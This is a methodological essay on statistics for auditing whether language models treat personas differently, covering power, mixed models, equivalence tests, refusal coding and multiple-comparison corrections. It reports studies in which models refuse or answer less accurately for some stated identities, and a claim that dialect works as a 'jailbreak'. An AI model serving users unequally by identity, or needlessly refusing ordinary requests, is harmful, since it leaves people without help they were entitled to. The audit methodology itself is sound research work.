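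Ball and colleagues found similar variation in a simple counting task. GPT-4 correctly counted the mangos in 48.2% of 20-word lists of "mango" and "peach", but its accuracy fell to 29.6% when the words were "airedale" and "aspidistra". Each figure comes from 500 lists, which gives the usual margin of error of about 4 points, but that margin reflects only the variation from which lists were sampled. Ball and colleagues conclude that such a margin is a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

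Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and found that in extreme cases the two standard tests, by participant and by word, could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Decades later, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reported that, despite such warnings, researchers still used pictures of a few Black and White people to represent whole groups and seldom accounted for the choice of pictures in their analysis.

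### How many biographies

Let $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy across all the biographies that an auditor might have written for one group. With $B$ independent biographies in each of two groups, the variance of the disparity is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{2\sigma_B^2}{B} + SE^2,$$

where $SE$ is the paired standard error from the questions and the randomness of the answers. The 2 appears because each group has its own biographies.

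Suppose $\sigma_B$ is 3 points and $SE$ is 1.19, as in the McNemar example. With one biography per group, the total standard error is 4.4 points, and unlimited questions would reduce it only to 4.2. With ten biographies per group it falls to 1.8, and with thirty to 1.4. For a measured gap of 3.1 points, the 95% interval runs from −5.6 to 11.7 with one biography per group and from 0.3 to 5.8 with thirty. The one-biography interval is optimistic because it treats $\sigma_B$ as known, while an auditor with a single text per group cannot estimate $\sigma_B$ and would have to take it from elsewhere.

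Matched pairs are more efficient because the effect of their shared text mostly cancels. The auditor then needs only the standard deviation of the disparity across pairs, $\sigma_P$, and the first term becomes $\sigma_P^2/B$.

### A model with random terms for questions and biographies

A mixed-effects model estimates these sources of variation together. For right and wrong answers, it predicts the log odds that the model answers question $q$ correctly for biography $b$:

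$$\log\frac{p_{qb}}{1-p_{qb}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_b + u_q + w_q G_b + v_b.$$

$G_b$ is 1 if the biography belongs to the less educated group and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_1$ is the effect of the group. The other terms are random, meaning that the analysis treats the questions and biographies as samples and estimates how much they vary. Some questions are easier than others ($u_q$), some produce a bigger gap between the groups ($w_q$), and some biographies get better answers than others in the same group ($v_b$). In R's lme4 package, the formula is

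`correct ~ group + (1 + group | question) + (1 | biography)`

If the auditor asks each question several times for each biography, they should add `(1 | question:biography)`, because the repeated answers resemble one another. The term `(1 + group | pair)` replaces the biography term when the biographies are in matched pairs.

Leaving out $v_b$ repeats Clark's fallacy, and leaving out the question terms discards the pairing. Mandujano Reyes (2026) found the latter when comparing six language models on 1,497 exam questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. When the only random term was for exam subject, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a term for the question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired calculation.

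Mandujano Reyes also found that, on simulated data, the software sometimes estimated every random variance as zero, which silently turns a mixed model into an ordinary one. Auditors with few biographies should expect the same problem. If an audit has three biographies per group and the fitted variance for biographies is zero, the most likely explanation is that three are too few to measure it.

Auditors can also use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the disparity each time. This works only if the units they draw are independent of one another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. Zhou and colleagues, in their study of how far persona effects carry over, resample questions and, where relevant, the identities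 in the profiles.

A weaker solution is to run one test by question and another by biography, and trust the result if both are significant. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, notes that separate tests of this kind do not keep false positives at the intended rate.

Other sources of variation, such as templates, can be added to the model in the same way. Together, omitting them can make standard errors too small. In two applications where language models did the scoring, Messing found that standard errors calculated without accounting for choices such as the judge and the prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

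### The smallest disparity an audit can detect

Power is the probability that an audit finds a significant disparity when a true disparity of a given size exists. The usual target is 80%. For a test at the 5% level, the smallest true disparity that meets this target is

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE.$$

For right and wrong answers to $n$ questions, with one run each, the paired standard error is roughly $\sqrt{s/n}$, where $s$ is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction. The auditor can estimate $s$ from a small pilot. In the invented example, $s$ was 95/817, or 11.6%, so the smallest detectable disparity was 3.3 points. If the true disparity were the measured 3.1 points, a repeat with new questions would have only a 73% chance of reaching significance.

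Solving the formula for the number of questions gives $n = 7.85\,s/\delta^2$. The number needed quadruples when the disparity halves, so with the same share of changed answers, detecting a disparity of 3 points takes about 1,010 questions, 2 points takes 2,280 and 1 point takes 9,100.

Software that ignores pairing can give a different number of required questions. The main formula in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. For a drop from 80% to 77%, it gives about 2,940 questions, compared with 1,010 when pairing is taken into account. The library also has a simulation that accounts for shared difficulty and suits persona audits better.

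When questions are scarce, repeated runs help up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and even infinitely many runs would lower it only to 6.6. An auditor who counted the ten runs as 1,980 separate questions would mistakenly believe that the test could detect a difference of 4.2 points.

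*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the planned sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, instead of the number of responses. For a claim about a group, the number of biographies limits how small a disparity the audit can detect. With $\sigma_B$ at 3 points and one biography per group, the smallest detectable disparity would be at least about 12 points, however many questions the audit used.

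Low power also makes significant results misleading. In the 817-question audit, a measured gap must exceed 2.3 points to be significant. If the true gap were 1 point, any significant result in the right direction would therefore be more than twice the true gap. Small audits that report large disparities deserve suspicion for this reason, especially if nobody would have published a null result.

### When "not significant" can mean "no difference"

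A non-significant result may mean that the model treats both users alike or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. To claim that there is no difference large enough to matter, the auditor needs an equivalence test.

The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable disparity, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a disparity at or above the margin in favour of the first persona, and the other does the same for the second persona. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the auditor can call the results equivalent within that margin. A quicker check is whether the 90% confidence interval for the disparity lies entirely inside the margin.

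Suppose the margin is 2 points, the measured disparity is half a point, and 11.6% of answers change:

| Questions | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 817 | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | Not established |
| 3,268 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The audit with 817 questions is inconclusive. The largest audit shows a disparity that is real but smaller than the margin, which is not a contradiction.

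GPT-4's null result in the MIT study is inconclusive. On TruthfulQA, the model answered 79.93% of the questions correctly for the more educated American in the second set and 79.07% for the less educated one. Without pairing, the 90% interval for the loss in accuracy runs from −2.4 to 4.1 points. Pairing would probably narrow the interval, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell whether it would fall within 2 points.

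Auditors must set the equivalence margin before they see the data, because once they have seen the confidence interval they can always find a margin that contains it. The choice is partly ethical, since a two-point difference might be tolerable for trivia but not for questions about drug doses. Auditors can also use the usual difference between two ordinary users as a guide.

*A Calibrated Instrument* combines equivalence bounds fixed in advance with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Auditors can adapt the null test by running one persona twice and analysing the two sets of answers as if they came from different users. If the analysis finds significant disparities in much more than 5% of such comparisons, the observations have been miscounted.

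Showing that groups are equivalent also requires enough biographies. With 3,268 questions and a $\sigma_B$ of 3 points, an auditor would need about 20 biographies per group to establish equivalence within 2 points, even if the measured disparity were zero.

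## Deciding which answers count as refusals

The tests in the last section take scores as input. Scoring a multiple-choice answer as right or wrong is easy. To count refusals, an auditor has to decide whether the model declined in each reply, or write a program to do so. Researchers call this step coding. Coding errors can create a disparity between two personas that the model treats alike, or hide a real one.

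### Four ways to code a reply

The MIT team's rule for multiple-choice questions counts a reply as a refusal if it endorses none of the options. This catches evasions that no list of phrases would cover, but it also catches replies that ramble, or that narrow the choice to two options and stop. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) used a similar rule when Llama 3.1 8B filled in a survey as 627 invented people, counting a persona as refused if at least one of three runs produced no valid response. Under such a rule, the refusal rate rises as the auditor adds runs. Single runs in that study failed for 8% to 10% of personas. If failures at a rate of 9% were independent, three runs would bring the refusal rate to 25%.

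Other auditors use a program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", either at the start of the reply or anywhere in it. This is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it only detects the wording of a refusal, which may not match whether the reply gives the user what they asked for. The remaining options are human coders and a second language model, known as a judge, which receives the question, the reply and a written definition of refusal.

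The four methods can disagree about the same reply:

| Coder | Partial answer | Apology, then the right answer | Soft refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option chosen | Refusal, unless the reply settles on an option | Answer | Refusal |
| Opening-word list | Answer, unless it starts with a listed phrase | Refusal | Usually an answer |
| Human | Depends on the definition | Answer, if the coder reads to the end | Depends on the definition |
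| Model judge | Depends on the definition, often a refusal | Usually an answer | Depends on the definition, often a refusal |

Studies also use conflicting definitions of a partial response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, told coders to ignore any announcement and judge what the model delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer. They counted a reply as partial if it delivered only part of the request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, counted a reply as a partial refusal if it complied but added a disclaimer or ethical considerations. A complete essay with a warning at the top would be full compliance under the first definition and a partial refusal under the second.

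Clarifying questions are also hard to classify. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) instructed its judge to count soft deflections as refusals but to label a request for missing text as ambiguous. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used a judge that scored replies from 0 for a complete refusal to 100 for a direct answer, with 50 for a partial or heavily hedged answer. A scale avoids forcing borderline replies into a category, but an average of 50 could mean the model hedged every time, or refused half the questions outright and answered the rest directly.

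Partial refusals are hard to classify, even for people with written guidelines. Khorramrouz and Levy, who studied requests for harmful text about different groups, had two outside annotators code 500 replies. The annotators agreed on 95.8% of all replies but on only 48.57% of partial refusals.

It is safest to keep the categories separate and calculate the gap between groups for each. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that describe images of people, divided refusals into empty replies, general disclaimers about judging by appearance, and explicit refusals. Two of the six models refused often, and both showed a gap between ethnic groups in all three categories, so the gap probably did not depend on how refusals were defined.

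### A word list that can mistake an answer for a refusal

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used an opening-word list. Besides phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "it is not ethical", it contains "no," and "no.".

A third of their persona prompts began "Would a", as in "Would a Muslim person classify the following text as" offensive or not offensive. On the politeness and offensiveness tasks, another third asked the same thing after the words "Given a text". A model could reasonably reply, "No, a Muslim person would not find this offensive." That is an answer, and the program would count it as a refusal. ("Not offensive" is safe, because the list requires a comma or full stop after "no".)

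The number of such errors would depend on the persona. If a model treats one group as less easily offended than another, it will answer "No" more often for that group, which will raise the group's apparent refusal rate. The gap in apparent refusal rates between prompts with and without a persona would also grow, because the persona-free prompts told the model to classify the text, and "No" is not an answer to that instruction.

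The published figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. On the offensiveness task, Qwen 1.5 32B had a refusal rate of 51.98% on the prompts that let it answer freely and 17.27% overall. These free-answer prompts made up a third of the total, so nearly all its apparent refusals came from them. The same is true of Gemma 2 9B (39.65% and 13.18%). A model is most likely to write a full sentence starting with "No" when it can answer freely. Among the free-answer wordings, the odds of an apparent refusal were three to five times as high when the prompt asked "would a ... classify" as when it began "A ... would label this text as".

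But a model that is allowed to explain its answer can also refuse, so the refusals could be real. Counting the replies that matched only "no," or "no." would show whether they are.

The list probably misses some refusals as well. It contains "I'm not able" but not "I'm unable", and it lacks "as an AI", which the team elsewhere gives as an example of how a refusal opens. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues acknowledge that no humans validated the coding. They expect the true refusal rates to be slightly higher than reported, with the errors "likely to be evenly enough distributed to not change results". They consider only missed refusals, however, and without a human check there is no evidence that the errors were evenly distributed.

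### How coding errors create a disparity

Two numbers describe a coder's accuracy. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of true refusals that the coder flags. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. If the true refusal rate is $r$, the observed rate is

$$p = Se \cdot r + (1 - Sp)(1 - r).$$

Suppose a model refuses 3% of questions from each of two groups. The coder's sensitivity is 90% for both groups, but specificity is 99% for the first and 95% for the second. Among 1,000 replies to each group, the coder catches 27 of the 30 refusals. The coder also wrongly flags about 10 of the 970 answers to the first group and about 48 of the 970 to the second, so the observed refusal rates are 3.7% and 7.6%. The auditor would report that the model refuses the second group about twice as often, with a p-value below 0.001, and asking more questions would lower the p-value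 without correcting the error.

When refusals are rare, false alarms distort the observed refusal rate far more than misses do, because there are many more non-refusals to misread. In this example, losing one point of specificity adds 0.97 points to the observed rate, while losing one point of sensitivity subtracts only 0.03.

If the error rates are the same for both groups, the observed disparity is the true disparity multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$ (Youden's J), so the errors shrink a disparity but can't create one. With the first group's error rates, a true gap of 10 points would show up as 8.9.

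Coding errors are likely to differ between personas, because a persona can change how the model writes. Claude answered the Russian villager in mock-Russian English, which a coder might misread. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that model coders can do worse with certain linguistic styles or demographic groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that a comparison is unbiased only if the coding errors average zero at every combination of the variables under study, which in an audit means within each persona.

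### Correcting the observed rates

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$r = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0367 − 0.01)/0.89 = 3% for the first group and (0.0755 − 0.05)/0.85 = 3% for the second.

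The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each persona, using replies that people have also coded. If the auditor checked only the first group's replies and used those error rates for both groups, the second group's corrected rate would be 7.4%, and the false disparity would grow from 3.9 to 4.4 points. Any shared correction enlarges the observed gap because it divides the gap by a number smaller than 1.

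Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models made it look 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates gave a difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −63.5 to 52.8 points because the judge was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's answers. Judges are usually much better at recognising refusals than at marking biology, so errors this large should be rare in refusal audits.

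The corrected rate is also less certain than the observed one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + r^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of replies in the audit, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of answers and refusals that people coded by hand. With 200 hand-coded answers per group, the 95% margin of error for the disparity in the example would be at least 3.8 points, however many replies the audit contained. That is about as large as the false disparity itself. With 2,000 hand-coded answers per group, the margin would fall to about 1.2 points.

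The formula can give a negative refusal rate if the observed rate is lower than the coder's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often peer reviewers make similar comments, and set negative estimates to zero.

When refusals are rare, it is often simpler for people to read every reply the program flags. In the example, they would read about 112 of the 2,000 replies and confirm 27 refusals in each group, which would remove the false disparity. The auditor would still need to check a sample of unflagged replies, in case the program misses more refusals for one persona than for the other.

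### Stated identity against dialect

The definition of refusal determined the main result of *Dialect vs Demographics*, by Haq and Saldías. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B for a one-sentence response to each of 2,219 unfinished Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". In three versions of the prompt, the user said he was a sales executive and a Black, White or Singaporean man. The other three versions had no biography and gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard English. The experiment produced over 24,000 responses.

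Haq and Saldías flagged refusals with a phrase list, which included "please provide" and "I don't understand" as well as "I cannot". They divided the flagged replies into hard refusals, which openly decline, and soft refusals, such as a request for the full prompt. Qwen had no refusals at all. These are Gemma's results for 2,201 prompts in each condition:

| User | Hard refusals | Soft refusals | Refusal rate |
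|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black | 7 | 630 | 28.9% |
| Stated White | 15 | 440 | 20.7% |
| Stated Singaporean | 6 | 408 | 18.8% |
| African American Vernacular English | 3 | 116 | 5.4% |
| Singaporean English | 2 | 16 | 0.8% |
| Standard English, no biography | 5 | 95 | 4.5% |

In a mixed-effects model with a random term for the prompt, stating that the user was Black raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that he was White. Stating that he was Singaporean lowered it by 1.8 points. When the prompts used dialect instead of a stated identity, refusal was 0.6 points more likely with African American Vernacular English than with standard English, and 3.5 points less likely with Singaporean English.

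Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safety filters. The results for African American Vernacular English don't support that, because it got slightly more refusals than standard English. Refusals were much more common when the prompt included a biography, even for the White user. Only Singaporean English got fewer refusals than the control.

They also report a 400% increase in the odds of refusal for users who say they are Black. A simpler version of the mixed-effects model gives an odds ratio of 4.19, while the raw counts give only 1.6. The ratios differ because Gemma nearly always refused some prompts and almost never refused others, and the mixed-effects odds ratio describes the change for a single prompt. Refusal was already so likely or so unlikely for most prompts that this change made little difference, so the rates of 28.9% and 20.7%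 give a better idea of the disparity.

Nearly 98% of the refusals were soft. If Haq and Saldías had counted only hard refusals, they would have found more for the White user than for the Black user (15 versus 7). However, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 13% of the time.

It is debatable whether the soft refusals should count as refusals. Asking for the full prompt is a sensible response to half a sentence, and many of these replies would probably count as ambiguous under the rule in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Haq and Saldías argue that a real need for clarification would not vary with the user's identity. This is convincing for the comparison between the Black and White users, whose prompts differed by one word, but weaker for the comparison with the control, which lacked both the biography and the phrase "I need help with this". The Black user received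 more requests for clarification than the White user, but calling them all refusals makes the treatment sound harsher than it was.

### Checking the coder on a sample

Haq and Saldías tested their phrase list by hand on 504 replies. They drew 42 from each available combination of model, topic and flagged or unflagged status, giving 168 flagged and 336 unflagged replies. Two evaluators agreed that every flagged reply was a refusal under the study's definition, so precision, the share of flagged replies that are true refusals, was 1.000. One evaluator found three refusals among the unflagged replies and the other found two, so recall (sensitivity) averaged 0.985.

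Flagged replies made up a third of the sample but only 13% of Gemma's replies, so the recall estimate has to correct for their over-representation. If all the misses were Gemma's, about 1.5% of its unflagged replies in the sample were really refusals. At that rate, the program missed about 171 refusals among Gemma's 11,463 unflagged replies, and recall falls to 0.91. Because this estimate is based on only two or three misses, recall could plausibly be as low as 0.75.

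Auditors need to reweight precision whenever the sample changes the mix of replies within the flagged group or the balance between refusals and answers. If an auditor tests a coder with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on equal numbers of refusals and answers, precision will be 95%. In an audit where only 3% of replies are refusals, the same coder's precision is 36%, so nearly two thirds of the replies it flags are answers. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each sampled reply by the number of replies it represents. For Haq and Saldías, reweighting leaves precision unchanged because the evaluators found no false alarms in any part of the sample.

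They did not stratify the sample by persona, so we can't tell from it whether the error rates differed between the Black and White users. In this case, the gap is probably too large for coding errors to explain. The Black user got 182 more flagged refusals than the White user, so a gap would remain even if all 171 estimated misses had been replies to the White user.

### Agreement between coders

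Auditors often report how well two coders agree, but raw agreement is misleading when refusals are rare. If 3% of replies are refusals, a coder who never flags anything agrees with a perfect coder 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

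Suppose two coders each flag 30 of 1,000 replies as refusals and agree on 96% of all replies. Chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.31. If each had flagged half the replies, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the first pair agreed on only 10 refusals and each coder flagged 20 that the other did not.

Li and colleagues compared a GPT-5.5 judge with human labels for several features of refusals. For five features, agreement was 96.10%, but kappa ranged from 0.552 to 0.917. Kappa was undefined for hedging because neither the people nor the judge found it in any reply. The judge did well at deciding whether a model had complied, with 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.857. But 77 of the 100 replies were refusals of harmful requests, so that result would not apply to an audit of harmless questions with few refusals.

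Kappa can also be high when coders often disagree about one category. Khorramrouz and Levy's annotators disagreed on half the partial refusals, but their overall kappa was 0.84 because 86% of the replies were full refusals, which were easy to recognise. An auditor also cannot tell from kappa which coder is wrong, or in which direction. To correct a disparity, the auditor needs the sensitivity and specificity for each persona.

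Coders should not know which persona received a reply, because someone who expects the model to treat villagers badly may read an ambiguous reply to a villager as a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a good example of blind coding, in which the annotator saw shuffled requests and replies without the model's name or the judge's verdict. A persona audit should also remove the biography and mask clues in the reply, such as Claude's offer to talk about fishing. A model judge should be blinded in the same way, because it might share the bias being measured. Blinding won't remove errors caused by the wording of the replies, so the auditor still has to compare error rates between personas.

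### How reliable model judges are

Judges have mostly outperformed phrase lists in recent comparisons. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people coded 200 replies from 32 models. A common list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, most of which were worded indirectly. A model trained to recognise refusals had a kappa of 0.80 with the human consensus, close to the 0.81 between the two people. Phrase lists can also overcount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a list flagged more refusals than people did and agreed with them on only 80% of replies.

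Judges do best on clear cases. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human label for all 200 replies in a sample. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard, a model trained for this purpose, matched the human label for 96.3% of the replies on which the annotators agreed. Agreement fell to 89.5% when the researchers included disputed replies and used the majority label. The disputed replies included partial help and requests for clarification.

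When judges err, they tend to label answers as refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judges found all 20 refusals among 50 replies but also flagged five replies that the human annotators had considered answers by two votes to one. In seven of the eight disagreements in *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, the judges labeled a reply a refusal and the annotator did not. That study deliberately sampled difficult replies, so its 91% agreement probably understates the judges' accuracy. Still, over-counting refusals is a problem for persona audits, where false alarms easily outnumber true refusals.

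### What coding errors do to conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models' labeling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 text-labeling tasks from social science with 18 models, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, first with human labels and then with the models' labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and missed differences were more common than false ones.

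Good agreement among human coders did not predict a lower risk. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. Refusals are usually easier to recognise than ideology, so the risk in a persona audit may be nearer the lower end. However, results close to the significance threshold were unreliable in general.

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 remedies. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

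A researcher can also manipulate the result through the choice of coder. By picking from the 18 models and a handful of prompt wordings, someone could have produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. An auditor should therefore choose the definition of refusal, the judge and the judge's prompt before seeing any results by persona, and publish the replies so that others can recode them.

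## Correcting for many comparisons

The third set of biographies in the MIT study described 12 users. Testing them on three models and two sets of questions gave 72 comparisons with the baseline. If no biography made any difference, tests at the 5% level would flag 3.6 of the 72 on average, and tests at the 10% level, the study's loosest threshold, would flag 7.2. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{72}$, or about 97%.

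The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. It grows quickly because every new choice multiplies the number of tests. An auditor who scored refusals and tone as well as accuracy would have 216 tests.

### What a shared baseline changes

These tests are not independent because, for each model and set of questions, the auditor compares all 12 users with the same baseline answers. If the baseline answers are unusually good by chance, every user seems to get worse service.

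The expected number of false positives stays at 3.6, but they tend to occur together. If chance affects every condition's average equally and independently, the probability of at least one false positive among 12 comparisons with one baseline is about 32%, compared with 46% for independent tests. Across all 72 comparisons, it is about 90%. Audits that produce false positives therefore produce more of them on average than they would if the tests were independent, and several false positives in the same direction seem to confirm one another.

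Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave two models 1,055 programming problems. The prompt described one of 18 users, who differed in nationality, gender and experience, or, for the baseline, no user. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate for all 18 users than for the baseline, by 1.54 points on average. The comparisons share that baseline, and the team ran each prompt only once, so chance variation in the baseline score affects all 18 results. If the descriptions made no difference, the baseline would be equally likely to take any of the 19 places in the ranking, so it would come first or last 11% of the time. Treating the comparisons as independent would instead suggest that 18 results in one direction occur by chance about once in 131,000 audits.

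The other model, GPT-OSS-120B, was more accurate with each of the 18 user descriptions than without one, by 3.4 to 5.7 points, and every difference remained significant after correction. However, 275 of its replies without a description failed, mostly because the model ran out of space while reasoning, compared with an average of 203 with one. Failed replies seem to count as wrong, because the published accuracies match counts out of all 1,055 problems. With a description, the model solved 48 more problems on average, but it also had 72 fewer failed replies. Among completed replies, accuracy was about 50% without a description and 51% with one. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't reveal this problem because it deals only with chance.

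### Three corrections on ten p-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, $m$. With ten tests, the p-value threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.005. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or lower, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer results. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with

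$$\frac{0.05}{m - i + 1}.$$

The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and everything from there on is not significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, from 1995, instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The auditor ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, and the threshold at rank $i$ is $0.05 \times i/m$. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

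| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | Both methods |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Both methods |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | No correction only |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | No correction only |
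| 7 | 0.09 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | Nothing |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | Nothing |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | Nothing |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | Nothing |

Six results pass without correction, four under Benjamini–Hochberg, and two under either Holm or Bonferroni. If the second p-value were 0.0053, Holm would still keep it but Bonferroni would not. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the highest-ranked p-value that meets its own threshold and keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values. If the third p-value were 0.016, it would miss its threshold of 0.015 but still count, because the fourth passes.

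Holm suits an audit in which one false positive would do harm, for example by leading to a public claim that a named company's model underserves a named group. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many personas, where the auditor will retest the flagged ones and can tolerate a few mistakes. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) notes that Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid under a form of positive dependence between tests, which is roughly what a shared baseline creates. However, the 5% is an average over many audits, and with a shared baseline, most audits might have no false discoveries and a few might have a dozen. Dunnett's test, designed for comparing several groups with one control, takes the shared baseline into account and is a little less strict than Bonferroni.

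None of these methods fixes a p-value that was wrong to begin with. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg results side by side for 16 tests, and notes about its own data that adjusting a p-value doesn't change what was tested. A result that isn't significant after correction also doesn't show that the model treats two users alike. Showing that requires an equivalence test.

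### What survives in the MIT study

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report 144 comparisons between a biography and the baseline, 96 in tables and 48 in charts. Half of the chart comparisons repeat the TruthfulQA analysis separately for adversarial and other questions. If there were no real effects, on average 7.2 of the 144 would be significant at the 5% level and 14.4 at the 10% level. Neither version of the paper mentions a correction, and both use symbols for p < 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 instead of giving exact p-values.

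Of the 96 comparisons in the tables, 46 have a significance symbol, and 33 of these are at p < 0.01, where chance alone would produce about one. Seven of the 46 are improvements on the baseline. If the p-values are taken at face value, all 33 survive a Benjamini–Hochberg correction even with 144 tests, because the threshold at rank 33 is $0.05 \times 33/144$, or 0.011. The eight results between 0.05 and 0.1 fail any correction at the 5% level. The remaining five are between 0.01 and 0.05, and whether they survive depends on their exact p-values, which the symbols don't give.

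But these p-values probably count the four runs as separate answers. Recalculating the 96 tests from the published percentages, with each question counted once, gives 33 results below 0.05. About 28 of those survive Benjamini–Hochberg, and 19 survive Holm:

- Ten are Llama 3's losses on SciQ, two of them for highly educated users.
- Eight are Claude's losses on SciQ, seven for less educated users and one for an educated Iranian woman.
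- One is Claude's loss on TruthfulQA for the less educated Iranian in the second set.

None of GPT-4's results remains significant after Holm correction. Its six losses on SciQ for less educated users have p-values from 0.002 to 0.03, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps only the larger losses. The recalculation ignores the pairing of questions and the extra precision from repeated runs, so an analysis of the full data would probably find more significant results. The finding that Claude did worse on science questions for less educated foreigners withstands this objection, but the claim that all three models underperform for such users is vulnerable to it.

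The finding that Claude is less accurate for women than for men rests on three comparisons, each with p < 0.005. Three models, two tests and two education levels allow 12 such comparisons, and readers can't tell whether the researchers ran the other nine. The Bonferroni threshold for 12 comparisons is 0.0042, so a p-value just below 0.005 would not be significant after correction.

### Which tests belong together

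The result of a correction depends on which tests the auditor corrects together, a set called the family. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked 24 configurations of 17 models to assess pain in patients who differed only in race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons survived a false discovery correction across the whole set. A few survived when the correction covered one model at a time, and those favoured Black patients. An auditor can reasonably correct within a model to study that model alone, or across models to search all of them for any sign of bias.

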